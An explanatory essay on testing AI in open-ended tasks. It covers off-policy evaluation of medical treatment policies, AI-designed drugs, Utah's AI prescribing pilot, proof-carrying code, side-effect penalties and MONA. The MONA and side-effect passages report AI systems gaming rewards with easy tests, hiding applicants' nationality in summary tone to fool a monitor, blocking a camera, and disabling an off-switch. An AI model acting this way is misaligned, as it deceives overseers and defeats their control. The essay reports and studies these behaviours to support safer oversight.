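Suppose there are 200 similar patients and one decision, whether to give a certain drug. Doctors gave it to 40 patients, of whom 30 survived, and withheld it from 160, of whom 96 survived. Overall survival was 126 out of 200, or 63%. The new policy would give the drug 90% of the time. Each patient who received it gets a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each of the others 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The weights add up to 200, and the estimate is

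(30 × 4.5 + 96 × 0.125) / 200 = 147/200 = 73.5%.

The policy seems to raise survival by more than ten percentage points, but most of the evidence comes from 40 people. One more death among them would have lowered the estimate by 2.25 points, compared with only 0.06 for one more death among the other 160. The *effective sample size*, a standard measure of how much information remains, is (Σ w)<sup>2</sup> / Σ w<sup>2</sup>, or about 49 here. The 200 records therefore provide about as much information as 49 from patients whose doctors had followed the policy.

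The loss grows quickly with the number of decisions, because the weights multiply. Suppose the policy always picks one particular action and doctors pick that action half the time. After ten decisions, only one record in 1,024 agrees with the policy throughout, and the rest have a weight of zero. Ten thousand patients then provide about ten usable records.

Old records are therefore least informative about novel strategies. If doctors choose a treatment one time in 10,000, as in Google's estimate for move 37, about one record in 10,000 will contain it, and that record's weight could be as high as 10,000. If doctors have never tried the treatment, b is zero and there are no records of it to weight.

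More records can reduce the random error, but they won't correct for reasons that the doctors had and nobody wrote down. In the example above, suppose that the drug does nothing and that some patients were much sicker than others:

| | Given the drug | Survived | Not given it | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder illness | 30 | 27 (90%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Severe illness | 10 | 3 (30%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
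| All patients | 40 | 30 (75%) | 160 | 96 (60%) |

Within each row, the drug makes no difference. It looks good overall because doctors mostly gave it to people who were likely to survive anyway. If the records don't include severity, researchers see only the bottom row and estimate a 73.5% survival rate for a policy whose true rate would be 63%. This problem is called *confounding*. Random assignment, as in CAST, removes it on average, because a coin toss doesn't depend on how ill anyone is.

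### AI treatment rules for sepsis

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much to give and when. Doctors make many decisions about each patient in a few days, and hospitals record these decisions in detail, so sepsis became a favourite test for learned treatment policies.

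The best-known early example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*. They grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and had the AI choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. It earned 100 points if a patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Its estimated results were better than the doctors', and in a second set of hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

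Even a useless policy could produce that last pattern. A policy that always recommended moderate doses would match doctors' choices mainly in ordinary cases. Doctors would depart from it for the sickest patients, who need unusual doses and die more often whatever they receive.

*Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Gottesman et al., 2019) asked three questions about such systems: whether the AI had all the information that influenced the doctors (confounding), how many records bear on its policy (effective sample size), and whether it would behave as intended with future patients. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* (Jeter et al., 2019) looked at the doses the AI would have given individual patients and questioned whether they made clinical sense. The AI's better estimated score was weak evidence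 that its advice was good, though these criticisms don't prove that the advice was bad.

In septic shock, where blood pressure stays dangerously low, doctors start with a vasopressor called norepinephrine and sometimes add another called vasopressin. In a later, narrower study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They used records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, then tested the AI on records of other patients from those hospitals and of 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the US.

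| In the 227 other hospitals | Doctors | AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Typical time from start of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Typical norepinephrine dose at that point (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Estimates using importance weighting also favoured the rule overall. But in the smaller test set from the original hospitals, the interval ranged from clearly worse than the doctors to much better, probably in part because the set had 628 patients.

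The rule's recommendations differ greatly from the treatment in the records. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. Doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule recommended it, but they started it in the hour the rule picked for only 338 of them.

Among other checks for confounding, Kalimouttou and colleagues tested whether matching the rule was linked to dying in an odd rather than an even time block, which no treatment should influence, and found no significant link. They calculate that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result only if it shifted both the chance of matching the rule and the chance of dying by more than 45%. A factor that strong is plausible in septic shock. The model had no data on where the infection was or when doctors removed its source, for instance by draining an abscess, and either could matter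 a great deal.

The result also depended on how the researchers set up the problem. The AI's reward combined death in hospital with blood pressure, blood lactate, an organ-failure score and the norepinephrine dose. When the researchers gave all five measures equal weight, or used two-hour steps instead of one-hour ones, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. CAST gives researchers reason to be wary of a conclusion that depends on how much weight a few proxies get.

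According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, previous randomised trials failed to show that vasopressin significantly reduces deaths in sepsis, but they didn't test this rule. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at these decisions. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, which cites a further observational study from August 2025, says that early vasopressin may be reasonable for carefully selected patients but that the severity of the shock matters more than any time limit.

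Kalimouttou and colleagues want randomised trials before anyone uses the rule to treat patients. Such a trial would need about 4,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 36%. That number is large but not unreasonable, and doctors already know the drug's risks.

### Testing a new molecule in stages

Medicine accepts new treatments but exposes people to them gradually. After laboratory and animal tests, a phase 1 trial checks a drug's safety in a small group, usually of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests it in a limited number of patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more. Regulators can approve a drug whose mechanism is unclear if the trials show that its benefits outweigh its harms.

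Rentosertib is the best-known molecule designed by AI. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs. It blocks TNIK, a protein involved in scarring, which the company's algorithms had picked as a target. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that once researchers knew the shape of part of TNIK, the AI generated molecules that could bond to it and fill a deep pocket in the protein.

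In the phase 2a trial, published in 2025, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took either rentosertib, on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo for 12 weeks, according to BiopharmaTrend. The researchers measured how much air patients could blow out after a deep breath. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest once-daily dose, 60 milligrams, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo.

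The groups had only about 18 people each. If one person in the 60-milligram group had improved by 500 millilitres less, the group's average gain would have been 28 millilitres smaller. A side effect can also go unseen in a group this small, because one that affects 5% of patients has a 40% chance of not appearing among 18.

The trial did find effects outside the lungs. According to the study, as quoted in Drug Discovery and Development, serious side effects from treatment were rare and about as common in every group, and liver damage and diarrhoea were the side effects that most often led people to stop treatment. The drug's designers had aimed it at a protein involved in scarring, but it also reached the patients' livers and guts.

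Lung capacity is closer to what patients care about than extra heartbeats are, but it is still partly a proxy. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review from October 2026, says the drug could be a milestone if further trials confirm that it works. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received it in a phase 3 trial.

A novel drug can still hurt people in phased trials. But they volunteer after hearing about the risks, doctors watch them closely, and a bad drug reaches dozens or hundreds of people before anyone offers it to millions. CAST also shows why testing may have to continue after approval. Flecainide had been on the market for two years when the trial began, and its approval for one group of patients was little evidence of what it would do in another.

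### Keeping to familiar drugs

An AI can also be useful in medicine without inventing anything. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The company's chief medical adviser told KSL that if a patient needs anything else, the case goes to the company's clinicians (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

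The list of creams restores some of the missing isolation, because most of a cream's effect stays in the skin. It also rules out novel drugs. The AI might choose the wrong cream for a patient, but doctors know roughly how much harm each cream can do.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how physicians review the prescriptions:

| Stage | Patients | Review |
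|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician checks a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state and has to meet safety targets, including no serious side effects and 95% agreement between the AI and physicians. Finding no serious side effects in 100 patients rules out a rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. With 500 patients, the limit is about 0.6%.

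The agreement target measures how familiar the AI's choices are, not how good they are. An AI that chose better than physicians in 10% of cases would fail. Move 37 would also have failed if the commentators in Seoul had needed to approve it. This matters little for acne, since existing treatments work well and patients can try another. It would matter more for a disease like pulmonary fibrosis, where doctors have few good options.

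The third stage is also weaker than it looks against unnoticed mistakes. A patient with a rash will probably report it and get a review. If the AI mistakes another skin condition for acne and the patient doesn't complain, there is only a 10% chance that a physician will see that prescription in the monthly sample.

The company therefore needs its own reasons to be careful. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for 12 months but doesn't endorse the technology. The agreement bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output, and limits the company to the services in its approved proposal.

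Some doctors doubt that familiar drugs are enough to make this kind of prescribing safe. Utah had already let another company's AI renew existing prescriptions, which sounds even less risky than starting new ones. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that nobody had consulted it and that every refill calls for a fresh clinical judgement. A drug that was right a year ago can be wrong now if the patient has developed a side effect, started another drug that interacts with it, or stopped benefiting.

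The acne pilot partly addresses this objection. KSL reports that members of the state's medical licensing board helped develop it, and that patients have weekly check-ins and go to a clinician if they aren't improving.

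## Keeping the search inside a closed part of an open task

Utah's acne pilot makes an open task safer by limiting the AI to a few familiar creams, but this also prevents it from discovering a better treatment. Other methods allow more novelty or restrict it differently.

| Method | What it costs | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Let the AI search freely, but release only results that pass a checker | Good results that nobody can prove acceptable | A result passes and then does a kind of harm the checker doesn't cover |
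| Subtract points for side effects | Useful changes, and sometimes the task itself | The AI does nothing, or does damage that the penalty misses |
| Reward a step only if a person can see what it is for | Good strategies that no person would foresee | Steps that looked sensible turn out badly |

### A program that comes with a proof

An operating system sometimes has to run a stranger's code in its most sensitive part. For example, a program may want only certain packets of data from a network. It saves time to put the program's packet filter in the operating system's core, but a faulty filter there could corrupt the whole computer. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a way to run such code without trusting whoever wrote it:

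1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, which states what a program may do and under what conditions, such as which memory addresses it may read.
2. The stranger writes the program by any method. Software then derives a formula from the code, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The stranger proves the formula and sends the proof with the code.
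3. The owner's computer derives the formula again from the code it received, and checks that the proof establishes it.
4. If the proof passes, the computer can run the code any number of times without further checks.

Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes the check fail. If altered code still passes, it is safe too.

Necula wrote packet filters by hand in assembly language, which gives a programmer great freedom but normally no safety guarantees. The filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in a restricted language designed for safety, and checking their safety proofs took negligible time. An AI could find such a program by methods that nobody understands, provided that the search runs in isolation and only the program and its proof come out.

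The policy has to cover every way the released result could affect something people care about. Another of Necula's examples is a function that adds up a list of whole numbers. Its policy requires it to read only valid memory and, if it finishes, to return a whole number. A function that always returned 7 would pass, as would one that never finished. This policy may be enough if the owner only wants to protect the computer's memory, but not if the sum will be used as somebody's drug dose.

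The software that derives the formula also has to be right. In one later system it had 23,000 lines, and Appel (2001) points out in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that a bug there would lead people to prove and check the wrong formula. Appel instead describes the processor's instructions directly in logic and leaves out every step the policy forbids. For example, if a program may read only addresses 0 to 999, the description gives no next state for a program that tries to read address 1,000. A program is safe if it can never reach a state that has no next state.

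Any instruction that nobody has described is then forbidden. This may inconvenience programmers, but it can't let an unsafe program through. The supplier can also use a new kind of safety argument. The proof has to define every concept from basic logic, so the owner doesn't need to recognise the argument, just as they don't need to recognise the program.

A rule against any action nobody has described blocks unknown actions, but not unknown effects of permitted ones. A Rowhammer attack, for instance, uses only ordinary memory reads. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) discuss a looser rule, under which an AI managing a data centre may do anything within a safe range. They think such ranges are hard to set in open settings, where there are usually many ways to do the same thing.

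Necula doubted that this way of producing proofs would work for programs of realistic size, partly because someone has to find a suitable statement about every loop. AI has since removed much of that obstacle, as Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries show. But nobody will be able to find a proof for some good results, even so. The supplier can sometimes change such a result to make it easier to prove safe. For example, making a program check each position before reading from a list slows it slightly, but makes it easy to prove that the program never reads past the end. Similarly, a relief valve makes it easier to show that a boiler won't burst, whatever an AI does with the burner.

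A proof about a bridge or a drug covers only a model of it, so the real thing also needs tests that expose only a limited number of people to risk, such as phased trials.

### Subtracting points for side effects

Nobody can list everything a household robot might break. Some researchers therefore give the robot its usual reward minus a penalty for changing its surroundings, whatever the change is. In the version by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the robot receives at each step

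reward − β · d(s; s′).

Here s is the state of the world after the robot acts, and s′ is a *baseline* state, such as the one that would exist if the robot had done nothing. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

A simple choice is to make d equal to 1 if the robot can no longer get back to the baseline, and 0 if it can. But the penalty is then the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead uses

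d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 if it can't, so d is the share of all states that the robot has put out of reach.

Suppose that a room contains three jars, each either whole or broken, and that nothing else about the room matters. It then has 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 possible states. If all the jars are whole, the robot can reach all eight, since it can break any jars it likes. It can't mend them, so each broken jar halves the number of states it can reach:

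| Jars broken | States within reach | d | Penalty if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 8.75 |

With β = 10, breaking one jar to save two steps, worth a point each, would gain the robot 2 points and lose it 5, so it takes the longer route. With β = 3, it would lose only 1.5 points, so it would break the jar. The third jar adds only 1.25 to the penalty when β = 10, so a robot that had already broken two jars would break the third to save two steps, even if the owner valued all three equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from people.

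*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalises changes in how well the robot could pursue other goals. For an action a in state s, the robot receives

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)| / Σ Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅).

R is the reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the highest reward the robot could expect after action a if it then pursued extra goal i. Breaking a factory's machines, for example, would make many kinds of goods harder to produce, which would add a large penalty under any extra goal that involves one of those goods. The extra goals don't have to include what the designers want. In one test, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

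The formula also penalises *gains* in ability, to discourage the robot from disabling its off-switch. A robot can't pursue any goal once it is switched off, so disabling the switch raises its ability compared with doing nothing. When the formula penalised only losses, the robot disabled the switch.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds, and it got the best possible result in all of them. It avoided pushing a crate into a corner and bumping into a person, among other things. An ordinary learning agent failed in three of the worlds, and an early version of relative reachability failed in two. All of this depended heavily on the baseline:

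| Baseline | What it can lead the robot to do |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Take sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it, since eating it is irreversible |
| The world if the robot had never acted | Save a vase from falling off a belt, collect the reward, then put it back so that it breaks after all |
| The world if the robot had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these, but the penalty misses delayed effects unless the robot simulates what happens next |

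Too strong a penalty can stop the robot from doing its job. In most of Turner and colleagues' worlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the run, so the robot could no longer pursue any of its extra goals. This made the fraction in the formula 1. Finishing was therefore worth 1 − λ, and a robot with λ above 1 never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large λ and lowering it until the robot does something useful.

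The way the strength was chosen also weakens the evidence. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Nobody has that measure in a real house, so the experiments don't show that people could find a good β beforehand.

Exact relative reachability is also impractical outside toy worlds, because it compares every pair of states. The number of pairs grows from 64 with three jars to about 10<sup>18</sup> with 30. Attainable utility preservation should scale better, since it needs only a handful of extra goals. But both methods have trouble when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver does nothing. Spilling coffee in the car would bring no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

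*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to other ways of scoring actions and adjusts λ while the system is running. The method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This would help people choose the penalty's strength, as long as they can recognise undesirable outcomes. A limit on a rate is more suitable for small harms, such as broken jars, than for a disaster that must not happen even once.

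### Rewarding steps that people understand

An AI trained by ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each step for the rewards it will bring now and later. It can therefore learn to take a step just because it makes a later reward easier to get, even if nobody understands why the step helps. This is how Go programs learn brilliant moves, and also how AIs learn to exploit faulty rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues propose *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. Under MONA, the AI chooses each step to maximise

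immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate, made beforehand, of how much the step will help later. The AI gets no credit for what actually happens later. It can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments, giving both the same rewards at each step. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned points for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. One problem was to decide whether a triangle is isosceles. Ten tests that use only isosceles triangles can all be correct, but a program that always answers "yes" will pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write such easy tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but much higher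 on good tests that it hadn't seen.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones was always right, while judging by whether income exceeded expenses was right only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

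Ordinary training taught the model to hide a person's nationality in the tone of its summaries. One teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the teacher was Welsh, the summary was favorable and cited a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the summary was unfavorable and cited "very little disposable income". The monitor detected almost none of this, with an average penalty below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

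The experiment is weaker evidence that monitoring *causes* hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

In the third experiment, an agent in a grid world earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. With MONA, the agent pushed in a single box, as the designers intended.

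These tests are small, with either two steps or a toy world, and MONA has known gaps. It doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answer to each test. The AI still has a reason to persuade the overseer that a bad step is good. The overseer's approval also must not depend on what actually happens after the step. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a second, fixed model that read the summaries, the trained model went back to hiding nationality in them.

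### Why MONA would probably miss move 37

If the overseer's estimates were a perfect player's, MONA would produce perfect play. If they are an expert's, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the AI will do at least as well as the expert. It may do better, because it always picks the step the expert rates highest. But suppose a Go professional thinks the usual move wins 55% of the time and a strange one 45%, when the strange move really wins 60%. An AI trained on the professional's approval will play the usual move and give up five percentage points of win probability.

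Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA, because its purpose surprised people. In Go, that would be a pure loss, since winning is defined by the rules. In an open task, a strange plan with a high score may be a discovery, or its score may be wrong. People often can't tell which, and MONA rules out both kinds of plan.

The overseer could use a better predictor, such as a team of researchers or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. The overseer would then approve more strategies, but the predictor might not share the overseer's aims. In the loan experiment, traders who spotted the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would unknowingly reward the trick.

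Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, which they considered too weak to need it. They recommended better monitoring first. Agents have since become much more capable, and some have broken into other organisations' computers, so the case for using MONA despite its drawbacks is stronger now, at least for tasks where a hidden failure would be very harmful.

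### Judging work that has no exact checker

MONA depends on the overseer's judgement, and people may want an AI to help with that too. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge research. Each model read pairs of proposals for AI safety research and had to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test kept only judgements they felt strongly about. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the final 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time.

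Guessing would score 50% on average. A score of 60% means about 55 pairs out of 92, and guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time.

On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, a commenter objected that the test in *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor the model a fair chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both scores. The test also measures agreement with experts rather than whether a proposal would have worked, so it has the same weakness as the agreement target in Utah's acne pilot.

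Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They cite an experiment from their research programme, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central question of an unpublished research paper, and the paper's original authors then graded the result. In the two cases tried, the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the question. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models.

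There are also reasons to expect the gap to close. If agents can do all the engineering, researchers can test two ideas instead of guessing which is better. Once developers have collected enough expert judgements, they can train models on them. Some open-ended work becomes checkable when somebody writes a specification for it, as Anthropic and Theorem did when they turned fuzz tests into theorems. And mathematics requires judgement about which approach to try, yet by the end of the Riemann hypothesis proof, Claude had outpaced the mathematician guiding it.

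The mathematical example is less encouraging than it looks, because Claude could use Lean to check whether a proof worked. With a drug or a bridge, we find out clearly only after people have taken it or driven across it. Testing two research ideas is a good substitute for judgement if a failed test only uses up computing time, but not if it kills people.

Even an AI with excellent judgement could not prove that a strange plan was wise. A good record would be weak evidence about any one plan, as KataGo's blind spots showed. People would have to take the AI's word or test the plan where failure would do little harm.
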